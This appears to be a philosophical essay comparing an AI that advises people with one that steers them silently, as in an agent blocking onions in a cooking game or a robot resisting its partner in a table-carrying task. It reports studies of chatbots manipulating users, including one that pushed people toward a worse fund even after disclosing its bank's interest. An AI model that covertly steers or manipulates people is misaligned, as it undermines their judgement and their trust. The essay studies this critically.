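# Whether advice from an AI respects autonomy more than steering through actions

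## Advising someone and steering them by what you do

People influence each other's choices through what they say and how they behave, and AI systems that work alongside people can now do both. A chatbot can tell its user which loan looks cheaper, and a robot in a shared workspace can move so that its human partner takes the other route. Either kind of influence raises the question of whether it respects the person's autonomy, which means roughly that they run their own life by their own judgement. Many people assume that telling someone something respects autonomy more than steering them does.

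In a cooking game, an AI can either advise a person or steer them by what it does. The two share a kitchen and try to deliver as many three-ingredient soups as they can before time runs out. A soup made only of tomatoes scores twice as much as other soups, but the person doesn't know this and heads for the onions. The AI can say "fetch tomatoes", or it can silently stand in front of the onions so that the tomatoes are easier to pick up. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes a trained agent that blocked the onions in this way, in a version of the game where players can't speak. If both methods work, the soup and the score are the same, so any difference in respect for the person's autonomy must come from how the AI influenced them.

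### Kinds of advice

Advice is speech or text that tells a person what to do, or something relevant to the choice, and leaves the choice to them. "Tomato soup scores double" gives a fact without recommending an action. "I'd fetch tomatoes" recommends an action, and a player can follow it without knowing why. "Fetch tomatoes, because the soup scores double" adds a reason, which the player can check. They might find that the tomatoes are so far away that two onion soups take less time than one tomato soup. "Fetch tomatoes!" is a command when a head chef says it. From an AI teammate, the same words amount to a blunt recommendation unless the person thinks the AI is in charge, because a command depends on the speaker having the authority to settle the matter, which a teammate lacks. A command backed by a penalty is no longer advice.

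Researchers who study decision-making have mostly used "advice" to mean a recommendation of one option. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, thought this too narrow and added recommendations against an option, information about the options, and recommendations about how to decide. They ran two policy-capturing studies, in which participants judge a series of described situations and researchers work out which features influence the judgements. Decision-makers often preferred information. According to The Psychologist, they welcomed a bare "go for option X" only in particular circumstances, such as when they had explicitly asked an expert for it.

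The preference for information may be even stronger when the adviser is an AI. Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov studied what people want from advice on health and finance. According to a blog post about their work, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, people wanted only the options from an AI, but the options plus a recommendation from a human expert. These preferences don't settle what respects people, since someone may enjoy being told what to do.

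The philosopher David Enoch offers a deeper classification, because it covers actions as well as words. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), he separates three things that "giving someone a reason" can mean. Epistemic reason-giving points out a reason the person already had, as when someone mentions that tomato soup is worth double, which was already true. Triggering changes the facts so that something the person already cared about becomes relevant. A discussion of Enoch in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, uses the example of a person who already believes they must keep enough money for the rent. A new fact about their money makes that principle apply without giving them a new one. Requests and commands seem to go further and create a reason, which Enoch calls robust reason-giving. If you ask a colleague to read your mediocre draft, your request gives them a reason to read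 it.

In these terms, an AI that tells the person tomato soup scores double is pointing out a reason that already exists. If it stands in front of the onions instead, it creates a new reason, because the person already preferred short walks and now has to walk further to get the onions. That reason is real, and the person responds to it sensibly. But it has nothing to do with why tomatoes are worth fetching, and the person may finish the game without hearing about the double score.

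### Steering, force and getting in the way

Steering through actions means choosing how to act in a shared task in order to change what a partner does, without saying so. It doesn't have to obstruct anyone. Hong and colleagues also describe an agent that sets a plate down beside its partner, who picks it up and serves the soup.

An influencer can also steer someone without having a view about what that person should finally do. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), robots steer people to find out what they want. Making pancakes and making muffins involve many of the same steps, so a robot watching its partner often cannot tell which dish the partner intends to make. The robot therefore picks actions that bring the partner sooner to a point where the recipes differ and the next move reveals the goal.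 There are practical reasons to act instead of asking, so steering silently is not always a way of hiding something. Talk may be impossible or may interrupt another conversation, and some people have disabilities that make it hard to state their intentions. Even someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't specified milk or water, the toppings or the order of the steps, and a robot that asks about each of them becomes a burden.

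Steering works through the player's own decision, while force bypasses it. If the AI shoves the player across the kitchen or locks the onions in a cupboard, the player has nothing left to decide about onions. Blocking can be either steering or force, depending on the layout. In an open kitchen, the player can walk round the AI or wait, losing a few seconds. In a corridor one tile wide with no other way through, the AI standing in the same position cuts the player off from the onions completely.

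Two cooks in a small kitchen also get in each other's way all the time, mostly without steering each other. Whether a move is steering depends on why the agent chose it. For a person this is a question about intention, and a workable substitute for a machine is to ask whether the system chose the move partly for its expected effect on the partner. One can check this directly in the planner that Ghose and colleagues built, which weighs task progress against the information that the partner's next moves will yield. If removing the information term changes what the robot does, the original move was steering. A policy learned from data may contain no such term, and then one has to infer the answer from how the agent behaves with different partners.

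The fact that an AI has to stand somewhere does not justify choosing a spot in order to steer someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man, Jones, on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. That some bumping was inevitable does not justify what he did. Similarly, the small size of a kitchen does not justify standing in front of the onions on purpose, though something else might.

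### The two parts of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own values and assessment of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions philosophers have proposed for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern the ability to judge, which includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require the desires and values behind a choice to be in some sense the person's own.

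The main difficulty is saying what makes a desire a person's own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential view, a desire is mine if I also want it to be the desire that moves me. But whoever implanted the desire could have implanted that endorsement too, so the endorsement needs its own test, and that test needs another. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions on how the endorsement came about. Others require only competence, meaning a general capacity to respond to reasons. It is still hard to do without a rough notion of authenticity, because a person who reasons flawlessly towards goals that somebody else implanted is not obviously running their own life.

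In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply both parts to people who use AI when making decisions. On their account, a person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it in the rest, and not every loss is a harm. A programmer who has become worse at coding unaided, but works better with an assistant than they ever did alone, may have little to complain about. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

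In the kitchen, competence means being able to make an informed judgement about which soup to cook, and a player who does not know the scoring cannot do that, however clever they are. Authenticity matters because the player may not care about the score and may prefer to make onion soup. If an AI then steers them to the tomatoes, the player scores more points but does not get to do what they wanted, and neither of them may notice.

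Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires and judgements behind the act are their own. Blocking the onions slightly restricts the player's freedom for a few seconds, but it is much less obvious whether it also violates their autonomy.

### Respecting someone's reasoning and improving it

Respecting someone's reasoning means treating them as a person who judges for themselves what there is reason to do. Whether an influencer does this depends on how the influencer acts, not on what happens afterwards, including whether the person reasons well.

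An act can increase someone's autonomy without respecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up new careers and improves the student's critical self-reflection, so the student ends up more autonomous than before. The teacher has still treated the student as an object to be moved. The later gain in autonomy may outweigh a brief loss and justify the teacher's decision as a whole, but it does not make the manipulation respectful. If an honest conversation would have got the student into the same class, the teacher should have had that conversation.

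*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), draws almost the same line. It distinguishes process harm, in which a model tries to subvert a person's deliberation, whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, in which the person ends up with beliefs or behaviour that damage their interests. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds or their behaviour. The outcome measure is loose because it also counts changes that honest arguments produced. Even so, an AI's success at changing people's minds or behaviour seems a poor guide to how it tries to influence them.

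Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and evidence to assess, and it works only if the person finds them convincing. Coercion forcibly limits what a person can choose. Manipulation is neither of these, and people usually think it is wrong, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices, without removing any option or greatly changing its cost, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Whether and when nudges are manipulative is disputed.

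Each of the four can be done with words or with actions. One can coerce with a spoken threat, and Iago manipulates Othello by dropping a handkerchief where it will be found. Blocking the onions is hard to classify. It makes one option harder to take, which is more than a nudge does, and it resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls sludge, which is making an action harder than necessary in order to discourage it. In an open kitchen it falls well short of coercion. If it is manipulation, it changes the person's situation rather than her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this kind of manipulation, in which a malingerer fakes a suicide threat to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer but not the psychiatrist, who must still admit him because the hospital's rules require it at the officer's request. The blocked player is in something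 like the psychiatrist's position, except that the player knows exactly what has happened to her.

### The claim for words

One view is that advice respects a person's reasoning more than steering through actions does, because advice is given in words. A fair test of this view has to keep the person and the aim the same and change only whether the influence comes through words or actions.

The strong form of the claim is that speech is always more respectful than steering through actions. It reflects a common habit of equating rational persuasion with respectful treatment. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, calls engaging people in persuasion an essential way of recognising their rational agency, and argues that we have a presumptive duty not to give up on persuading others because we distrust their capacity to engage with moral reasons. But by persuasion Galley means offering reasons,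 which is speech at its best, while the strong claim covers all speech. An AI that falsely tells a player the onions are rotten shows less respect for the player's reasoning than one that quietly puts a plate within reach.

A defender could restrict the claim to honest reason-giving, but even that has critics. George Tsai argues that rationally persuading someone can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust in their capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good, and that offering reasons can then insult and intrude. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, agrees that such persuasion can be objectionable, but because it goes against the person's will. An example would be an AI that keeps explaining the scoring to a player who has asked for quiet. These examples damage the strong form less than they seem to, because the claim is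 a comparison. Silently blocking the onions may express just as much distrust as explaining the scoring, and the player has not asked for that either. Refuting the restricted claim requires a case where some action would have treated the person better than the honest words did.

The weak form of the claim is that advice is usually more respectful than steering through actions, and that an AI which knows little about a person should advise by default. A few cases of lying or nagging don't refute this. It would count against the claim if ordinary advice often changed what people do without their weighing anything, whether through its wording, its omissions, or their tendency to do what an AI suggests. The recommendation to advise by default could survive some of that evidence, because it also depends on which mistakes do more harm and which ones the person can notice.

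## The argument that advice respects reasoning more

The argument for advice rests on four features that speech usually has and silent steering seems to lack. Advice works by letting the listener see what the speaker intends. It gives the listener something to weigh. The listener can question it and reject it before anything happens. The speaker is also accountable if the advice turns out to be wrong. Philosophers developed most of this argument with human speakers in mind, and some of it fits an AI less well.

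The idea that talking is the respectful way to change what people do goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. As Cholbi (2016) points out, Mill ruled out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act well, but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Mill's remarks suggest that paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good, is wrong more because it bypasses the person's reason than because it limits their liberty. Anyone who defends advice on this ground has to show that advice works through the person's reason.

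### Advice is open

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished telling someone something from merely getting them to think it. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective suspects its owner. The detective may well form the belief, but nobody has told him anything, and the plan fails if he realises that somebody planted the handkerchief. Telling therefore seems to need an intention that the audience can see, but Grice thought that this wasn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it, yet the head would convince her whatever she thought of his purposes. By contrast, a man who sees a drawing of his wife with a lover will suspect her only if he thinks the artist is informing him of something and not just doodling. So on Grice's account, to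 mean something is to intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention.

Grice compares a policeman who stops a car by waving at it with one who stops it by standing in its way. The wave works only if the driver understands that the policeman wants the car to stop, while standing in the road works just as well if the driver thinks the policeman is lost in thought. An AI that stands in front of the onions in the kitchen is like the policeman in the road. The player may work out why it is there, but it would block the onions just as well if it had simply frozen. Saying "Fetch tomatoes" is like the wave, because it has no effect if the player thinks it is only a test of the loudspeaker.

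Grice required recognition of the speaker's intention to be, for the audience, "a reason and not merely a cause". He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and the intention behind it. Grice thought the grunt would mean nothing, because the man can't decide whether to blush. This matters for respect because advice leaves the decision with the player, who learns what the AI wants or believes and can act on that or ignore it.

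Some actions, such as waving or pointing, can communicate as openly as words. An AI could point at the tomatoes instead of naming them and be just as open. The argument therefore supports communicating over silently arranging things, and it supports speech only because speech is the usual way to communicate.

A more serious difficulty is that an open statement can serve a hidden aim. Grice's theory allows for this, because he counted only the speaker's primary intention as part of what the speaker means. If I give a man information to get him to do something, what I want him to do is not part of my meaning. An AI can therefore tell a player, truthfully and openly, that tomato soup scores double in order to keep the onion counter free for itself. Even a lie depends on openness, because a player who is falsely told that the onions are rotten will believe it only if she thinks the AI is informing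 her. Designers can also build in an aim that the listener never hears about. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, a 2020 paper on algorithmic advice, contrasts goal-directed advice with adoption-directed advice, which is meant to get people to take it up. Someone who receives adoption-directed advice may assume that it is the best available.

A defender can reply that silent steering hides more. Someone who receives advice knows that the adviser is trying to influence them, and can ask why. The adviser could also state the further aim. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gives some reason to doubt how much that helps. In an online experiment, people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting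 the worse fund cut that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the choice. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also moved people towards it, but significantly less.

Knowing about the bank's interest didn't protect the participants. But disclosing an interest is different from disclosing an aim. A customer who is told "This bank earns money from your choice" can still think the recommended fund is good, which they couldn't if they were told "I am trying to get you to pick the worse fund." And respect depends on how the influencer behaves, so a chatbot that admits its interest treats people somewhat better than one that hides it, even if both influence their choices equally.

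### Advice gives the listener something to weigh

The player can weigh the double score against the longer walk, but much advice gives no such reason and says only "fetch tomatoes". Even a bare recommendation shows what the adviser thinks is best. If the player knows that the AI has read the scoring rules and is usually right, she has a good reason to follow its advice. But that reason concerns the AI's reliability, and it doesn't let her weigh the case for tomatoes herself. If she acts only because the AI said so, she is deferring to it.

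People who receive advice often say they judge it by its reasoning. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of advice on a financial problem, written in the style of an AI, an expert and an online community. When asked what had guided their ranking, 65.6% named clear reasoning and only 7.0% named the displayed source. Their rankings partly fit this, since 47.8% put the expert-style advice first even when it carried no label. But people don't always know what influenced them, and they can mistake a confident tone for clear reasoning.

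A list of options falls between a recommendation and a reason. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes clinicians choosing treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI gave some a recommended treatment, some a set of options to consider, and others a set to avoid. Clinicians who saw options to consider picked one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, against 15.6% for clinicians working unaided. When the listed plans were good, the share rose from 29.7% to 57.2%, and when they were poor, it rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. The two increases did not differ significantly. Listing a plan was apparently enough to make clinicians choose it more often, whether it was good or poor. But they were also judging for themselves, since they chose an unlisted plan more than four times in five when the listed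 plans were poor.

### The table-carrying experiment

An experiment with a robot called HERB compares words and actions directly. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) asked people to carry a table out of a room with the robot. The pair could turn the table so that the robot faced the door or faced into the room. Facing the door was better because the robot's forward-facing sensor could then see the exit, but the participants didn't know this. The table also started slightly turned, which made the worse arrangement look closer and tempted people to choose it.

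Participants worked online, clicking buttons to rotate the table and watching videos of the result. If the person and the robot tried to turn it in opposite directions, the table did not move.

In pilot studies, people had lost trust in a robot that never gave in, so the researchers built one that decides whether to give in by estimating how willing its partner is to change course. They call the chance that a person switches after a clash of movements "adaptability" and the chance that a person switches after a spoken command "compliance". The robot starts with rough estimates of both, taken from earlier participants, and revises them after every move. Its reward was 20 for leaving the room the better way and 15 for the worse way, and each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.9. Holding out for three extra steps would earn at most 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6, so a robot that expected its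 partner to resist that long had reason to give in at once and get 15.

The researchers divided 151 people in the United States between three versions of the robot. One disagreed only through its movements. Another could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The share of people who changed to the better arrangement was 60% with the silent robot, 100% with the robot that gave commands, and 79% with the robot that said it thought it knew best. The rate with commands was significantly higher than the other two, but the difference between 79% and 60% was not statistically significant.

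After each run, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the robot was trustworthy. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested whether the average ratings lay within half a point of each other. The test showed this for the command robot and the silent robot, so giving orders had not noticeably reduced trust. It did not show this for the silent robot and the robot that claimed to know best, and Nikolaidis and colleagues concluded that the latter had not kept people's trust. That goes slightly too far, because failing to show that two averages are close does not show that one is lower.

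They then wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, and ran a follow-up with 52 people in which it said "I know the best way of doing the task". 90% adapted, compared with 79% for the original wording, but the difference was not significant and the trust ratings were similar.

The participants' comments show that they took the two kinds of speech differently. People who heard a command tended to look for a good reason behind it. One thought that "it wanted to see the doorway", which was correct, and another thought that it was easier for the human to move than for the robot. A few thought the robot wanted to be in control. People who heard the robot claim to know best were more suspicious. "He thinks that he knows better than me," wrote one, and another suggested that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". In the follow-up, one participant wrote that "the robot was wrong,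 which made me not trust it".

The 100% figure comes from a robot that could both move and speak, and some people gave way after a single clash, before it had spoken, so the result can't be credited to words alone. More importantly, none of the robots gave the actual reason, which was that the robot's sensor faced forward and it needed to face the door to see where the pair was going. In the command, the robot told people what to do, and in the other sentence it claimed only to know best. Nikolaidis and colleagues call the latter "why" information, but it gives no more of a reason than "trust me" does. They suggest that future work try a more informative explanation that mentions the camera. The experiment compares movements with words, and commands with claims to know best, but it can't show what happens when a robot gives its partner a reason.

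They contrast their result with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which people preferred messages like "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them than with messages that only described what the car was doing. A driver can look up and see the obstacle, but HERB's partners had no way to check whether it knew the best way, even when it said so more firmly.

The experiment therefore supports the objection more than it supports the claim that advice gives people something to weigh. The command that everyone followed didn't explain why one arrangement was better. It may still have given people a practical reason to comply, since the table moved only when both partners turned it the same way. Once the robot had said which way to turn, agreeing was a sensible way to get the job done, even for someone with no view about which arrangement was better. And 40% of the silent robot's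 partners kept to their own plan, though they didn't know that it left the robot unable to see the exit, so neither robot's partners were in a position to judge which arrangement was better.

### What people want from an AI adviser

In *Autonomy or Guidance* (2026), Wiesenfeld and Nov showed laypeople four designs for advice, which they based on moral debates about whether outcomes or agency matters more. In both a health scenario and a finance scenario, participants rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. Wiesenfeld and Nov have also found that people want only information from an AI, but want a recommendation as well from a human expert.

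Wiesenfeld and Nov think the contrast between AI and human advisers shows that people assign them different roles. If so, people want an AI to give them something to weigh, and would rather it didn't tell them what to do.

Wiesenfeld and Nov themselves raise complications with these preferences, quoted in *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*. Earlier research found that people follow a human's advice much more readily than an AI's, but that the difference almost disappears when designers make the AI seem human. The preference for bare information may be just as easy to change. Wiesenfeld and Nov also note that many people still use AI agents that make decisions for them, whatever they prefer in a hypothetical scenario.

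*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates an AI adviser's recommendation from the reasons it offers. Participants could prefer an adviser even when it didn't recommend the option that their measured values favoured. When they considered the same advisers for tasks in which the AI would have more autonomy, more of them opted out of using one at all, even when the advisers agreed with them on both the decision and the reasons. People who are happy to take advice from an AI may therefore be unwilling to let it act.

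### The listener can refuse before anything happens

Advice lets the player disagree before anyone acts, when disagreeing takes little effort. Telling her "Fetch tomatoes" changes nothing in the kitchen. She can ask why, decide that the tomatoes are too far away and carry on to the onions, losing only the second or two it took to listen. If the AI blocks the onions instead, she learns about its plan only when she finds her way blocked, and she has to walk around the AI to reach them.

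People seem to value this even when they have to give something up for it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants played a negotiation game with three kinds of AI help, including an adviser and a delegate that negotiated on their behalf. The delegate produced the best results overall, yet 107 people said they would use the adviser if they played again, and 47 said the delegate. Many of those who chose the adviser mentioned trust and control, and one wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." But they also often credited the adviser's performance, so some may have thought it worked better. A delegate also differs from a partner who steers without asking, because the person it acts for has agreed to it.

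People often can't question what they are told. HERB's partners could press buttons to rotate the table but couldn't reply, so they couldn't ask what was wrong with turning it the other way. A satnav that tells a driver to turn left in twenty metres leaves no time for discussion. Refusing can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the advice itself. A doctor who overrules an algorithm's warning may have to justify that to the hospital, and a junior employee may not feel free to ignore the boss's suggestion.

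An adviser can also discourage questions without preventing them. Galley describes two ways to get someone to defer. In blunt deference, A tells B to believe something because of some consideration, without expecting B to see why it counts. In subtle deference, A does expect B to see why, but leaves no room to argue back, as in "stop arguing and just think about what I've said". Galley thinks that, of the two, only subtle deference counts as persuasion, but objects to it because A takes on an authoritative air and doesn't return the respect A asks for. An AI that meets every objection by restating its case more slowly would be doing much the same.

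Most current chatbots answer questions, which is an advantage over a robot that can only push. But people could also question the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, and it still persuaded many of them to choose the worse fund. Being able to question an adviser helps people who know what to ask and whose adviser answers honestly.

Actions can also leave people a chance to refuse. In the table-carrying task, the silent robot showed its disagreement by turning the opposite way from its partner, and the table stayed still until one of them gave in. 40% of people resisted the robot, and they could refuse before anything happened as easily as they could have after a spoken suggestion. Speech has a larger advantage when steering uses up the person's time or changes her options before she notices it.

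### The speaker answers for what is said

People who tell us things take some responsibility for them. A review of the philosopher Richard Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews opens with Sang-Hee telling a friend that the store closes early tonight. The friend believes her and changes their plans, and can complain to her if she was wrong. Had the friend merely noticed Sang-Hee hurrying towards the store, they might have drawn the same conclusion, but it would have been their own, and they could hardly complain to her if it was wrong.

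Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that telling gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Evidence, such as a wet pavement that shows it has rained, supports a conclusion regardless of what anyone intends by it. When a speaker tells someone something, they freely assure the listener that it is true, and the listener relies on that assurance. Moran therefore distinguishes believing the speaker from believing the statement. A person can believe a statement because they have worked out that the speaker is probably right, without trusting the speaker.

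Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* takes up an obvious worry about this. If a listener believes a speaker only because she has judged the speaker reliable, she is using the speaker as she might use a clock, which isn't answerable for the trouble it causes when it is wrong. It is then unclear why the speaker should take responsibility for her judgement. Hinchman answers that the speaker takes on this responsibility by addressing her in the way distinctive of telling, which is to invite her trust.

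If that is right, advice treats the listener as someone who is owed an honest account, and silent steering doesn't. If an AI tells a player that tomato soup scores double and this is false, the player can hold that statement against it. If the AI instead steers the player by standing in front of the onions, it has made no statement the player can hold against it, however badly the steering turns out.

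An assurance alone doesn't make a belief well founded, since a sincere but foolish adviser can take full responsibility for terrible advice. The defender can accept this, because taking responsibility is supposed to show how the speaker treats the listener, not that the speaker is right. But this reply assumes that the speaker can take responsibility for advice, and it is unclear whether an AI can.

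On Moran's account, the speaker must give the assurance freely. An AI can produce the sentence "I promise you it's true", and it can apologise if the claim turns out to be false. But it does not, or may not, risk anything by giving an assurance, as a person does. If Sang-Hee's assurance proves false, her friend can reproach her, and she may feel ashamed or lose the friend's trust. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no standing with the user to lose, and whether it undertakes anything freely depends on disputed questions about what kind of thing it is. Many people would say a user ought to treat it as Hinchman's worry describes, as a sort of clock that produces sentences.

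The company behind the AI can answer for it instead, by correcting errors, compensating people and facing a court. But the company itself hasn't told anyone anything about tomatoes, and it may never learn that its system did. Its accountability is closer to a manufacturer's guarantee on a thermometer. The guarantee is valuable because it gives users someone to complain to, but a company could just as well guarantee a robot's movements, so this gives advice no special advantage over action.

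It can also be hard to tell whose advice an AI is giving. *Directional AI Advice* describes a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital, where researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medications. AI advice can lean in a particular direction partly because of choices designers and regulators make, and patients bring that lean with them to the doctor. A patient can ask a doctor why they are wary of drugs, but if she asks the chatbot, she may get a fluent general answer that leaves out the people whose choices shaped its advice.

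If people notice this gap, that could explain the different roles Wiesenfeld and Nov found. Following a recommendation takes more trust than accepting a fact one can look up, and people may want recommendations only from someone who can be held accountable for them. But the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people think human experts are better at the job.

For an AI, then, this is the weakest of the four considerations. It still leaves a smaller point in favour of advice, because a statement can be checked and, if it is found false, someone can be asked to explain it.

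### When good reasons still fail to respect someone

An adviser could do everything described so far and still treat the listener badly. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) calls such advice paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the listener's reasoning. For example, an AI might explain the scoring system only to players it has classified as slow, starting before they have had a chance to look at the board and ending by asking whether they understood. Even if everything it says is true and relevant, and the players can see what it is trying to do and can ignore it, many would feel insulted. Tsai's account explains why that reaction would be justified.

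Tsai holds that the wrong lies in damaging the value of the person's life. Davis, in the reply *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, holds that it lies in going against the person's will. The two accounts lead to different judgments in practice.

A player might welcome the condescending explanation without minding its tone or suspecting the distrust behind it. Davis would have little to object to, since nothing has happened against her will, but the distrust that concerns Tsai would still be there. Davis would object to an AI that keeps explaining after a player has asked for quiet, even if no distrust lies behind it. Davis's account is easier for a designer to act on, because an AI can ask people whether they want explanations and remember the answer. Tsai's requires looking at why the system explains things to some people and not to others.

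Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, defends rational persuasion against Tsai. Bondy argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it must be epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their own knowledge. But Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, so it doesn't show that the ideal is disrespectful. Galley similarly argues that Tsai's examples depend on factors outside the method of persuasion.

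Both replies make it harder to defend speech in general. As defenders exclude more cases of disrespectful speech for falling short of proper persuasion, their claim covers less of what people and machines actually say. An AI always explains something in a particular tone, at a particular time and for a particular reason, so the listener can't receive the method on its own.

On some subjects, even careful speakers find the problem hard to avoid. Marshall observes in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people often hold on to political beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends and family, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Someone who wants to change such a belief can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive. They can bring them up, which suggests that the other person hasn't reasoned well. Or they can appeal to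 them without saying so, for instance by making the opposite view seem popular among people like the listener, which Marshall counts as manipulation. Marshall thinks political persuasion can be justified overall and still leave the persuader with something to apologise for.

None of this shows that acting silently would be better. Someone who can't discuss a friend's politics without insulting them would hardly treat them better by secretly changing what they read. The comparison is closer in small practical matters. If a player has asked for quiet, an AI that puts a plate within her sight and reach may well treat her better than one that explains for the fourth time why the soup is ready to serve.

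### Ordinary advice and speech in general

The argument works well for the kind of advice its proponents usually have in mind, in which a colleague says what she thinks and why, has no hidden purpose, listens to the reply, and will be embarrassed if she turns out to be wrong. A colleague who silently moves the files so that you pick up the right one is doing something that needs more justification.

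But the argument doesn't show that these merits must occur together, or that speech must have them. A liar's intention to inform is as plain as an honest person's. A barked order may be easy to refuse but give the listener nothing to think about, and a notice on a wall may contain a complete explanation but can't answer questions. Someone who tells only the truth can still choose which truths to tell. Showing that all speech respects reasoning more than steering does would require a merit that every utterance has just because it is spoken, and the only merit guaranteed that way is that the listener knows somebody is trying to communicate.

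An AI can speak to someone without giving the reasons that ordinary advice includes. When HERB said "I think I know the best way of doing the task," it gave its partner no reason. HERB could have said in about the same time that the sensor had to face the door. The partner could then have weighed that against whatever made the other arrangement attractive, and might have replied that they could see the door themselves and were happy to steer.

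## How steering through actions reaches or avoids a partner's reasoning

An action can give someone a reason, just as words can. Suppose the AI in the kitchen delivers a tomato soup while the player is watching, and the score rises by twice the usual amount. The player learns the same fact she would have learned if the AI had told her "tomato soup scores double", and she can decide for herself whether the extra walk is worth it. If the AI stands in front of the onions instead, she learns nothing about the score.

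How far an action engages a partner's reasoning therefore depends on how it works. It can show the partner something, make an option more burdensome, make an option easier or more noticeable, or instill a habit that outlasts its cause. A single action often does more than one of these.

### Four ways to change what a partner does

Showing includes demonstrations, such as delivering the soup, and other actions that let a partner infer something. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2026) describes two people who meet in a narrow corridor. One steps to the left, the other infers from this how the first means to pass, and both get through without speaking.

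Jiang and colleagues trained robots to be easier to read in such encounters by rewarding them for transfer entropy, which measures how much watching the person in the corridor reduces an observer's uncertainty about the robot's next step. If the robot steps left half the time and right half the time, but always to the side the person leaves free, an observer who ignores the person has one bit of uncertainty. An observer who watches the person has none, so the transfer entropy is one bit. A robot with a high value responds to people consistently, so they can learn what it will do. In simulations and virtual trials, the reward helped the robot's partners both cooperate and compete with it. In later trials with physical robots, it helped people cooperate with the robot but made them worse at competing with it.

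Someone who can read a robot's movements can think about where it is going and how to respond, but has to guess why it is going there. The reason hardly matters in a corridor, but it can matter in the kitchen. A player who sees the AI walk past the onions to the tomatoes can tell that it is fetching tomatoes, but its reason might not apply to her. For example, the tomatoes may be closer to its pot.

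Blocking makes an option harder to take. The player can still decide sensibly whether onion soup is worth the detour, but the only new consideration is one the AI has created. She may also wonder why the AI keeps standing there and guess that it objects to onions. In that case she has learned something from the blocking, but the evidence is unclear, because an AI that had frozen or was saving the onions for later would look much the same.

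Setting a plate down beside someone makes an option easier and more noticeable, but an action can do one without the other. A plate within reach saves the player steps, which is an ordinary reason to pick it up. A brightly coloured plate that is no closer than the others saves her no steps and influences her only by catching her eye. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* notes that placing food at eye level in a cafeteria neither informs people nor forces them, and the same is true of the bright plate. With a plate beside her, the player can consider whether the soup is ready and whether she has something better to do, but she doesn't get to consider why she, and not the AI, should serve it.

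Habits are harder to assess. Hong and colleagues suggest that if an agent keeps someone away from the onions for long enough, the person's strategy may change, so that they keep avoiding onions even when the way is clear. The player might expect the AI to come back, which is a reasonable prediction from experience even if it's wrong. Or she might have stopped thinking about onions at all, in which case she isn't weighing any reasons to avoid them. The difference would show if the rules changed to make onion soup the valuable one. A player who had learned to look at the scores would notice and switch, while a player acting only from habit would keep walking past the onions.

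### How an agent learned to pass plates and block onions

Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could get people to play better. They trained their agents on recordings of people playing with each other, a method called offline reinforcement learning. They chose this method because trying out tactics on live partners could be unsafe outside a game, and because they doubted that anyone could write a realistic simulation of all the mistakes people make.

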